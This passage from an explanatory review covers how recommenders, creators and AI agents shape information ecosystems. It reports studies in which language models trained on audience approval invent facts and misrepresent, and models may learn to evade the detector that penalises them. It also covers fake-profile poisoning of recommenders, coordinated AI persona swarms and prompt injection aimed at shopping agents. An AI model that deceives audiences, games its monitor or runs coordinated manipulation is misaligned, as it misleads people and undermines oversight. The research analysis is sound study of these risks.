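A test that covered only the first period would favour the first policy, even though that policy does much worse afterwards. The local newspapers in the earlier example closed for the same reason.

An ecosystem-aware recommender would choose recommendations for all users jointly and predict how creators will respond. Boutilier and colleagues also want it to share information with creators. A creator whose videos fail may not know whether the cause is lack of demand for the subject, poor quality or too many similar videos. The platform can often tell, so it could steer the creator towards a subject with unmet demand. It would have to coordinate this advice to avoid sending too many creators to the same subject. It could also reduce the risk for creators who try something new.

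Someone has to decide whose losses are acceptable. In the example, the indifferent user gets 5 instead of 6 in every period, and the first creator loses part of their audience. Economists call the rule for weighing such gains and losses a social choice function. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that no single rule is right for every case, and they want designers to state openly which one they use.

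Creators may also try to exploit the system. If the platform asks how many users they need to stay, they have a reason to exaggerate, though not so much that the platform gives up on them. If two creators share an audience and the platform asks one to change subject, that creator may refuse in the hope that the other will change instead. The proposal is a research agenda, and its example assumes fixed tastes, no rival platforms and exact knowledge of when creators will quit. If the second creator would in fact have stayed with three users, the indifferent user's sacrifice would achieve nothing.

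### Writing for an AI ranker

Some recent studies replace the equations with language models that write and rank actual text. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated creators who keep rewriting documents to improve their place in a language model's ranking. Each round had three steps:

1. A language model ranked the documents that competed to answer each query.
2. A statistical model picked the five measurable features, such as length or the density of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth from the rest.
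3. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to bring them closer to the winners on those features, under instructions not to invent facts.

The simulation ran for 20 rounds on six kinds of content, including shopping, news and debate. A language model from a third company scored the documents' quality every five rounds.

In all six cases, resemblance to the winners became less correlated with quality. The correlation fell from 0.202 to 0.095 on general web questions, and the average drop across all six was 0.068. The researchers then repeated the exercise with randomly chosen target features for shopping, debate and news. The correlation hardly changed for shopping and rose slightly for debate. For news it fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 when the rewriter copied the winners. The decline therefore seems to come from trying to rank higher, and not merely from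 repeated rewriting.

Average quality barely changed in several of the six cases and rose for shopping, with no steady decline overall. The documents became only slightly more alike, if at all. The simulation therefore supports the claim that competition can make a ranking less informative even if the content gets no worse, which is narrower than the claim the clickbait model supports. The ranker never changed, and creators received a much clearer signal about what it rewarded than they would in practice.

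*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found that, when choosing among existing social media posts, language models from several companies favoured those that were longer, more negative, more opinionated and less conversational. News and social concerns were 27.6 percentage points more common among the posts the models recommended than among those they did not recommend. If platforms relied on these models, creators would have a reason to write more such posts, but the study did not measure how creators respond.

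### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, directly on an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model produced two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on them and chose one.

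The researchers tried two training methods. One trained the model on whichever message the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task and used GPT-4o to detect harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback, which on average won more often.

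| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages with misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Messages with another harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | Not measured |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | Not measured |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
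| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons and fell in the other, Llama's disinformation on social media. El and Zou use "Moloch's Bargain" to mean competitive success gained by sacrificing a model's truthfulness and safety.

The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger and clearer than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in a thousand. It could easily be noise, since three runs of the detector on the untrained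 model's pitches flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of them. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled and three runs of the detector gave almost the same result.

"Disinformation" here means only that the detector found numbers that were not in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. This test would miss a false claim without numbers and would flag a correct figure from outside the source.

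The main limitation is the simulated audience. GPT-4o-mini played characters described in short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Real people may know that a claim is false, or find out later and stop trusting the source. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the models still learned to win. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Some of the harms therefore depend on how the researchers simulate the audience.

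They also tested one of the trained models, Llama, on people. Participants preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The persuasive gain therefore carried over to people in that task. Few of the pitches contained deception, so the test does not show that people rewarded it. The researchers did not test election statements or social media posts on people.

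The experiment also did not include a market in which rivals adapt to one another. Each model learned from contests between its own messages. El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but they infer it from what a single model learns when an audience's approval is its only reward.

A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar problem in a setting where invented facts are easier to recognise. Models played the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the reward was the change in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. For the smaller of two Qwen models, training raised the average increase in that belief from 49 to 86 percentage points when the juror began at 10%. Invented claims rose from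 about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more when they tried to interest buyers in a house or gave advice on nutrition, tasks they had not been trained on.

This experiment found a much larger effect than *Moloch's Bargain* in the same direction, though it was not a replication. The results also suggest a reason for the effect. Logical argument, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were all among the tactics most strongly associated with a change of belief. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first. Some of the invented claims were not deliberate lies, because the models also became worse at recognising that their own claims were unsupported.

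Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded with further training. Deducting points for each forbidden tactic cut the use of these tactics by more than half. Adding examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model brought the reduction to 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the same language model served as the juror, detected the forbidden tactics and set the penalties, so the trained models may partly have learned to avoid detection.

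The models also ended up less persuasive with the penalties than without them. If only one company adopted such penalties, it would be at a disadvantage, like the creator whose plain posts compete with a rival's sensational ones. Companies could keep the penalties more easily if their competitors had to adopt them too.

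## What happens when many accounts are AI agents

Part of the audience that creators compete for is now software. An automated account may be a simple script that clicks on whatever its owner chooses, or an AI agent that reads posts and decides how to respond. Unless the platform detects these accounts, it uses their clicks, replies and follows as popularity signals and training data, as it does with human users. Automated accounts can therefore change what people see even if no person reads their posts.

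### How automated clicks reach people

Automated accounts can influence recommendations most directly through popularity ranking. In the urn model, two posts start with one click each. If an automated account adds eight clicks to one post before anyone else arrives, that post's expected final share of clicks rises from 50% to 90%. If both posts already had 500 clicks, the same eight would raise it only to 50.4%.

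Automated accounts can also create false associations between items. Many recommender systems rely on item co-occurrence, which means suggesting an item to people who liked a different one because the same users tend to choose both. A common measure is

similarity = users who chose both / √(users who chose the first × users who chose the second)

Suppose 100 people play a hit song, and 20 of them also play an obscure song that nobody else plays. Then 25 automated accounts play the hit together with an advertiser's jingle. The hit now has 125 listeners. Its similarity to the obscure song is 20/√(125 × 20) = 0.40, and its similarity to the jingle is 25/√(125 × 25) = 0.45. The system will recommend the jingle to the hit's fans ahead of the obscure song, which 20 people chose to play.

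### How far coordinated accounts can get

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) measured how much of ordinary users' feeds a coordinated group could fill with items it was promoting. The closed-loop simulation had 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of them promoted by the group. The users' starting tastes came from real records of news reading, film ratings and music listening. In each of 30 steps, the coordinated accounts interacted with the promoted items and the recommender updated its scores. Ordinary users then received lists of ten items and reacted to them, and the recommender updated again.

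The main measure is the share of places in ordinary users' lists taken up by promoted items. The researchers ran each simulation with and without the coordinated activity, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the difference between the two shares in percentage points, averaged over ten pairs of runs.

| Ranking rule | News | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
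| Most popular first | 2.6 | 14.1 | 47.0 |
| Popularity mixed with personal taste and other signals | 8.4 | 15.6 | 39.4 |

The coordinated accounts carried out 1,120 actions in each run, and the users' lists had at most 60,000 places. In the music simulation, popularity ranking could therefore turn each action into as many as 25 extra displays. A looser group, which spread its actions over time, achieved less. But it also acted half as often, so the comparison doesn't show whether timing or volume made the difference.

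A trained model was harder to influence. The researchers trained LightGCN, one of the recommenders from the shopping simulations, on film ratings and injected fake profiles that linked a promoted film to popular ones, as in the jingle example. Injection rates of up to 15% had essentially no effect on ordinary users' lists. At 25%, promoted films gained about 3.5 percentage points, whether they were previously obscure or popular. Fake profiles that rated only the promoted film had almost no effect at any injection rate. The 25% figure comes from nine films and one way of building fake profiles, and Li, Shao and Lyu warn against treating it as a general threshold.

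A platform's usual accuracy checks might miss such an attack. In a smaller test, the attack tried to get one obscure film into users' top 20 recommendations. Raising the injection rate from 10% to 20% increased its success rate from 5% to 97%, but the recommender's accuracy at predicting real users' choices stayed at about 7%, the same as with no fake profiles.

The most effective realistic defence was to lower the rank of items that attracted unusually synchronised activity. This reduced the promoted items' exposure in all six combinations of dataset and non-random ranking method. Adding variety to the lists, or penalising items that resembled one another, didn't help on average. However, the simulated platform could detect synchronised activity without error. On real platforms, fans, protesters and emergency volunteers also act together, so Li, Shao and Lyu recommend closer checks and mild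 restrictions instead of automatic suppression.

The simulation measures exposure, not persuasion, and does not estimate how common such campaigns are. When the researchers added more users to the music simulation but kept the number of coordinated actions the same, the promoted items' share fell.

### Coordinated personas and the 2026 midterms

Older networks of automated accounts tended to repeat one script, which made them fairly easy to recognise. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about AI personas that coordinate while seeming to be unconnected people. They worry most about false consensus, because people judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others appear to think.

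Such groups would also make the combined judgment of crowds less reliable. The average of many people's estimates is often better than an expert's, but only if the people judge independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator supply one opinion, and a reader who counts them as a thousand independent opinions will trust it far too much.

Some of the predicted harms would affect people who never encounter a fake persona. Once users know that such personas exist, they may dismiss real people as bots. Platforms and users may also rely more on follower counts as a sign of authenticity, which would give celebrities more exposure and everyone else less.

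This is a forecast, and past campaigns give some reason to doubt it. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the cost of human labour limited that campaign and that language models remove the limit. Language models could plausibly increase the volume and quality of messages, but it is less clear that this would have changed many votes, since field experiments on online political persuasion have found modest effects at most. Schroeder and colleagues propose, among other measures, continuous monitoring for improbable coordination, public audits, and an international observatory backed by the United Nations.

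The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested a related fear, that realistic fakes would mislead voters. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that more than 200 such ads had appeared by late October, and *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) gives the sum spent on them. But Harvard's Ash Center, which studies democratic government, knew of no standout case by late October in which deepfakes had significantly misled a group of voters. Kotran (2026) quotes this finding in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* and admits that his earlier predictions were too pessimistic.

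The Ash Center's finding is good evidence against the most dramatic prediction, that a single fake would deceive a large block of voters. It is much weaker evidence about coordinated personas, because a successful campaign would consist of many ordinary-looking comments, none of them newsworthy. The finding also predates election day, and a search for striking cases can't detect a small shift spread over millions of people.

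### A social network for AI agents

Nearly all of Moltbook's users are AI agents. The site, which is modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and upvote in topic forums while people watch. Meta has owned it since March 2026 and, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026), also hired its two founders. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that prompts each agent every few hours to check the site and decide whether to post.

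The site soon became famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion. People turned out to have a hand in much of this. Owners write the files that set an agent's personality, and they can tell it to post at any time. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated how often they do so from the timing of posts, using

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

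An agent that posts every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. If its owner prompts it at irregular times, the gaps between posts vary more and the score rises. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% scored above 1, a sign of human influence, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes he traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

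An accidental test supports the method. The site went offline for 44 hours after a security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Still, timing doesn't always show whether the owner or the agent is in control. An owner can schedule advertisements at regular intervals, and Li found no relationship between an account's timing and promotional language in its posts.

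The number of agents is also a poor measure of how many independent participants the site has. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed. In his own data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened.

Even so, attention on Moltbook is distributed much as it is among people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found that a few posts became very popular while most attracted little notice. Unlike in human communities, however, upvotes grew less than proportionally with the size of a discussion.

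### Recommending forums to agents

Most recommender systems rely on each user having lasting tastes that a model can learn from past behaviour. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested whether this holds for agents on Moltbook. Their data covered 175,021 agents, about 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments over ten weeks. They kept the 79,643 agents with at least five posts or comments, trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks, and tried to predict which new forums each agent would use in the tenth.

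The table shows how the methods did with ten recommendations per agent. The last column gives the share of an agent's forums in the test week that the method found, averaged over agents.

| Method | What it relies on | Agents with at least one correct forum | Share of forums found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | Forums that the same agents use | 4.50% | 2.36% |
| LightGCN | The network linking agents to forums | 4.45% | 2.36% |
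| SASRec | The order in which an agent used forums | 4.59% | 2.32% |
| Popularity | Total activity in each forum | 4.36% | 2.32% |
| BPR-MF | A learned profile of each agent | 3.12% | 1.53% |
| UserKNN | Agents with similar histories | 2.94% | 1.52% |
| HybridMF | A learned profile plus the text of posts | 2.75% | 1.31% |
| ContentBased | Similarity to the agent's own posts | 1.10% | 0.56% |
| Random | Nothing | 0.00% | 0.00% |

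The first four methods were statistically indistinguishable, and ItemKNN was significantly better than each of the four below them. So no method beat a plain list of popular forums by learning about individual agents. Lack of data can't fully explain this, because even among agents with at least 100 posts or comments in the training period, the learned profiles of BPR-MF found 0.24% of forums, against 0.84% for ItemKNN.

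Weighting activity by the upvotes it had received helped the simple methods a great deal. The popularity list found 5.30% of forums instead of 2.32%, and ItemKNN found 5.58%. BPR-MF barely changed. A platform that used this weighting would also give more influence to anyone who could manufacture upvotes.

The agents' descriptions of themselves were poor predictors of which forums they used. An agent that called itself "crypto-native", for instance, would not reliably turn up in forums about cryptocurrency. Recommendations based on descriptions alone found 0.11% of forums, and combining them with ItemKNN brought no consistent gain. This was a weak test of personality, since 37% of active agents had no description and the typical one was 33 characters long. But *MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month, also found that agents kept only loosely to their stated personas.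 After receiving many upvotes, they posted more, and their posts moved further from those personas. Agents without firm tastes may still respond strongly to what a platform rewards.

Li, Han and Zhang suggest several reasons why personal profiles were of so little use. Many agents run on the same few language models, few have a full memory of earlier visits, and nothing in their setup requires them to have preferences about what to read. The researchers could not test these explanations, because the data doesn't identify each agent's model or include its private files.

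There are other grounds for caution:

- Moltbook keeps no record of what each agent was shown. If the site displayed popular forums prominently, agents may have used them for that reason, whatever their preferences.
- Only forums that were new to an agent counted as correct. An agent that returned to the same poetry forum every day would have a very stable preference, and the test would ignore it.
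- The test rests on few events. Subtracting the study's training data from its totals leaves at most 488 new pairings of an agent with a forum.
- The division between methods is less tidy than the researchers suggest. They group LightGCN with those that don't depend on user profiles, but it does learn a set of numbers for each agent.

The researchers compared their results with published findings about people rather than running the same test on a human platform. Some of the agents were acting on direct human instructions. The study shows only that personalisation added little on Moltbook in early 2026, not that AI agents in general have no learnable tastes.

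If agents on human platforms behave similarly, they could weaken recommendations for people. Models would learn from a mixture of personal tastes and generic activity, and the platform could also draw the wrong conclusions from its tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a personalised system succeeds with 30% of people and 10% of agents, while a popularity list succeeds with 20% of people and 22% of agents. If half the accounts in the test are agents, the personalised system averages 20% and the popularity list 21%. The platform would choose the popularity list, and the share of people getting a successful recommendation would fall from 30% to 20%. Li, Han and Zhang propose identifying agents and leaving them out of both training and testing.

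### Agents that follow the crowd

Agents can also affect people by reacting to one another's choices. In a study published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026, Feng, Hitz and colleagues compared how easily people and language models are swayed by what others do. *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026) ("How AI agents can influence the spread of ideas on social networks"), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes the design. In one task, respondents gave their opinions on energy policies and were told what share of other people supported each. In the other, they decided whether to switch to a new messaging app and were told how many acquaintances already used it. The human answers came from two earlier experiments, with 277 and 284 participants. The researchers then gave the same tasks to five language models.

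The models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices before they made the same choice. The researchers used these results in a simulation of 18 real friendship networks among American teenagers and gradually replaced people with AI agents. Across 155,520 runs, behaviour spread further as the share of agents rose, and even a fairly small share increased the number who finally adopted it.

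An invented example shows how one agent can have such an effect. In an office of ten, one person uses a new messaging app. Two of the others will switch once two colleagues use it, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Nobody switches, because only one person has the app. If an AI agent that needs only one colleague to use the app replaces one of the two, the agent switches, which makes two users. That is enough for the other person who needed two, and the rest then switch one at a time until all ten use the app.

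The outcome depends on people's thresholds as much as on the agent. If nobody in the office had a threshold of three, the spread would stop at three users. The simulation also put AI agents in the place of teenagers' friends, but people may pay less attention to accounts they know or suspect are artificial. The language models answered survey questions, and nobody observed them influencing users on a real platform.

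In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups made up only of AI agents, which repeatedly chose between two options. They concluded that agents can reach agreement by following the majority in groups larger than people can manage. On a platform, majority-following could combine with popularity ranking. Each agent's like would raise a post's visible support, which would prompt more agents to like it and push it higher in people's feeds. No experiment described here has tested this combination.

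### How much of a feed AI writes

How much this matters on human platforms depends partly on how many accounts and posts are artificial. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*, reports that Pangram found signs of AI generation in 41% of long-form LinkedIn posts, the highest share among the platforms it compared. The figure excludes short posts and comments, although the article's summary applies it to LinkedIn posts in general. Pangram makes software for detecting AI text, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

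Any such estimate depends on the detector's two kinds of error:

share flagged = (AI share × share of AI posts caught) + (human share × share of human posts wrongly flagged)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and flags 41% of all posts as AI-written. If it wrongly flags 1% of human posts, AI wrote about 45% of all posts. If it wrongly flags 15%, AI wrote about 35%. AI text would be very common in either case. Detection errors matter much more where AI text is rare. On a platform where AI writes 2% of posts, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human posts would flag 6.7% of all posts, more than three times the true share.

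The estimated share of posts written by AI also doesn't measure exposure, since a thousand posts that nobody sees count the same as a thousand popular ones. It doesn't measure how many accounts are AI agents either. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a post about a new job is still a human user with human tastes. An agent that only likes, follows and shares writes nothing for a text detector to examine, but it still adds to the popularity counts and training data that shape everyone's feed.

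## What happens when AI agents choose information for people

User-side agents can affect what people read without posting or liking anything. They make the last selection before a person sees the content, so their choices matter even if no platform changes its ranking.

### From a request to a shortlist

Usually a person opens an app, and that app's ranking model then chooses from the app's own items. With a user-side agent, the person states a need first and the platforms respond. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, divide the process into four steps:

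1. The user describes a need, such as a first guitar for a child. The agent combines this with what it knows of the user's history and sends the same structured request to every platform.
2. Each platform's recommender picks an item from its own catalogue and writes an explanation of why it fits.
3. The agent ranks the competing offers and shows the user a shortlist, with reasons.
4. The user picks one item or none. The user's later verdict can go into a record of how reliable that platform's claims were.

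Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, writes the agent's part as a function. In slightly simplified notation,

shortlist = f(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, g, h),

where each R is one platform's list, g is the user's stated goal and h is the user's history across all the platforms. A shop knows only what a customer did in that shop, so no single platform has h. The platform also no longer controls the final ranking rule, f, which belongs to the user or, more realistically, to whoever built the agent.

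The user, the agent and the platform have different aims. In Sun's example, a user wants a light laptop with a long battery life, the agent turns this into "under 1.2 kg and at least 16 hours", and the platform wants a sale. Problems can arise between any two of them. If the request is vague, the agent may buy the cheapest laptop with decent reviews. The platform may infer more about the user from the request than the user meant to reveal, and sellers may write product data specifically to pass the agent's checks.

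### How much people can delegate

Sun applies this only to transactions, on the grounds that nobody can enjoy a song or a video on someone else's behalf. But an agent can still choose the song. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, treat delegation as a matter of degree. It works best when people can state their preferences in advance, when a machine can check the result, and when a mistake is cheap or reversible. These are some of their examples:

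| Decision | Preferences easy to state | Result easy to check | Stakes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder printer paper | High | High | Low | Agent |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Agent and human |
| Morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Agent selects, human reads |
| Choose what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Human |
| Plan a honeymoon | Low | Low | High | Human, with the agent's help |

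The news briefing matters most for the information ecosystem, and its ratings look too generous. A reader can check whether the stories in a briefing are real, but can't easily tell what the agent left out. The stakes are low for a single reader, but much higher if the same software selects the news for millions of people every day.

Platforms already compete for people's attention, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect them to compete for agents' attention too. They foresee inflated product data, synthetic content and prompt injection, which means hidden instructions aimed at the agent's language model. Advertising would also have to change, because a sponsored banner is worth little if no human sees the page. Users may find advertising harder to notice if payment instead affects the data that agents read.

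### Six platforms compete for three places

Hong and colleagues tested such a market in a simulation, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash playing the users, the agents and the platforms. They used real Amazon customer histories for musical instruments, video games and sports goods. For each request, they held back one item that the customer had bought and rated at least four stars out of five, and had the model write a request that the item would suit. They measured accuracy by how often the held-back item reached the agent, the shortlist and the shopping basket.

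Six platforms each made one offer, and the agent could shortlist three. Two platforms stressed evidence and limitations, two balanced benefits against drawbacks, and two exaggerated. The last two didn't invent facts, but they wrote confidently and chose mostly favourable facts.

When an agent asked all six platforms, the held-back item was among the options in nearly nine tenths of cases, compared with about a fifth when the user entered one platform at random. Users also bought it more than four times as often. However, much of this gain follows from how the researchers stocked the platforms. Most items were in only one catalogue, and the paper's own formula gives 20% and 87% before any language model ranks anything. Someone who already knew which platform stocked the item would gain much less.

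Adding platforms eventually reduced purchases of the held-back item. With 24 platforms instead of six, the item was 8 percentage points more likely to be among the offers but 13 points less likely to be bought, because more offers were competing for the same three places on the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six made the item 38 points more likely to be shortlisted but only 2 points more likely to be bought.

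The exaggerating platforms made a third of the offers but won 73–78% of first places. In separate runs where all six platforms followed the same policy, users bought something about 10 percentage points more often when the platforms exaggerated than when they were strict. A platform that judged its explanations by sales alone would therefore learn to exaggerate.

Giving the agent a track record for each platform removed most of this advantage. After each purchase, a language model compared the platform's explanation with the user's simulated review and noted whether the review supported the claims. The agent kept the ten latest notes on each platform. A platform that had admitted a flaw did not lose credit when the user encountered that flaw. With these records, the exaggerators' share of first places fell to 36–41%, close to their share of offers, and purchases of the held-back item rose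 by about 6 points.

The paper's abstract attributes the exaggeration to competition, but the researchers assigned each platform a fixed policy. The simulation shows that exaggeration would be rewarded, but it didn't test whether platforms would discover this on their own. El and Zou's experiments make it plausible that they would, since models trained on audience approval mostly became less accurate. The simulation also didn't test whether the track records would still work if platforms tried to manipulate them.

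Track records would be harder to keep for news than for products. A guitar buyer finds out within weeks whether the neck is too wide, but someone who reads a misleading article about a trade agreement may never find out that it was misleading. If the reader enjoyed the article, an agent that learned only from its user's satisfaction would record the source as reliable. The agent would also need outside evidence, such as published corrections or fact-checks.

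### The case for agents that serve their users

In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) called agents of this kind "Attention Guardians". In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) build on the idea to argue against today's recommender systems, which they say rely on mass surveillance, concentrate power, reduce people to their clicks and weaken people's control over their attention.

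Today's recommender systems need surveillance because they learn what a post is about, and who will like it, largely from the behaviour of millions of users. A system built on a language model can instead learn this from the post itself and from what users say they like. Lazar and colleagues conclude that users or regulators could therefore forbid the collection of behavioural data without making recommendations worse. But an agent that works across platforms may hold a fuller record of a person than any platform has had, and Sun warns that this creates unprecedented privacy risks. Agents will reduce surveillance only if the user controls that record, for example by keeping it on their own device.

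AI agents could also weaken the power of large platforms. A platform with more users collects more data, which improves its recommendations and attracts more users. An agent's ranking depends mainly on an existing language model, so a small company could offer a good agent. The agent could also gather friends' posts from several platforms, which would make any one platform easier to leave. But platforms can block agents, and few companies can afford to train the best models. Lazar and colleagues accept that agents could become another way for technology companies to control people's lives. Whether power spreads out therefore depends on who runs the agents and the models behind them.

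The strongest argument for agents is that they can give people more control over what they see. Someone who keeps clicking on angry posts but would rather see fewer of them can tell an agent so, ask why a post appeared, and correct the agent's description of their interests.

*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) shows that an agent can tailor recommendations to a user's request without the platform's cooperation. The program starts from the ten related items that a platform displays beside the item the user is viewing. A language model picks the most promising one, and the program opens its page in the background and adds the related items shown there. After eight rounds, the model chooses a final ten. When the request was for five films from before 1990 and five from later years, the agent's list met it in 68% of cases and the platform's own list never did, even though the model was given titles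 without dates. For a balance of cheap and expensive household goods, the agent's list succeeded in 64% of cases, compared with 16% for the platform's. Sato simulated the platform with a recommender built from public data, and the tests measured whether the lists met the request, not whether people liked them.

Giving users more control over what they see can reduce its variety. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, users saw fewer tweets from the other political side. Lazar and colleagues consider fears of filter bubbles exaggerated, because most people don't choose a narrow bubble when they could, and because users can ask an agent for variety. But they also note that only a small minority of people use the controls platforms already offer. If the same is true of agents, the default settings will determine what most people see, and the company that sets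 them will have much of the influence that platforms have now.

### Serving each user and serving everyone

Even an agent that follows its user's considered wishes may not serve the public. In the earlier example of the local newspapers, readers slightly preferred the national story, so an agent following that preference would make the same swap that closed the papers. Lazar and colleagues point out that users can't express a wish for a healthy public debate through any single click, and they suggest writing such values into an agent's instructions. Someone would have to choose those values, and a user with full control of an agent could delete them.

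Agents can also interfere with one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents shared resources such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

Good information does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents chose between two servers, each trying to get its own job done. In one test with nine agents, server A could take six jobs and server B two, and every agent saw a correct record showing that A, which had been out of service, was working again. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose A. The servers completed six jobs when they could have completed eight, because B received none. Each agent had a two-in-three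 chance of success at A, while a single agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed.

The agents made the same choice because they had the same accurate information and reasoned in the same way. When the researchers gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, two of the other models tested spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs.

### When everyone's agent makes the same choice

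Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. One danger is that a single fault affects all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is better than what it replaces.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is also available to its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

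In an invented example, two good candidates and one bad one apply. A firm's own evaluator ranks the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. The algorithm never ranks the bad candidate first, and ranks them second 39% of the time and last 61%. Neither method favours one good candidate over the other. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
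|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.8% | 19.5% |

Switching to the algorithm lowers a firm's risk whichever method the other firm uses, so both firms switch. Each then has a risk of 19.5%, compared with 18.5% if neither had switched. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose must take the algorithm's second choice. With separate evaluators, someone else assesses the remaining candidates afresh.

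The theorem depends on a hired candidate being unavailable to the other firm, but any number of people can read the same article. For information, the greater concern is that agents make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent whether a story is true, and each agent is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the number of people misled averages 50 and nearly always falls between 30 and 70. If all the agents use one model and make the same errors, there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are.

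The average is 50 in both cases, but the risks differ. If errors are independent, a misled person can ask a neighbour, whose agent will probably have given the right answer. If everyone relies on one shared model, they all get the same one in twenty stories wrong, and comparing answers doesn't reveal the errors. Testing only each agent's accuracy would not distinguish the two cases.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, then n agents carry about as much independent information as

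n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

agents whose errors are unrelated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model. By this formula, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about 1.5. A market of ten agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent.

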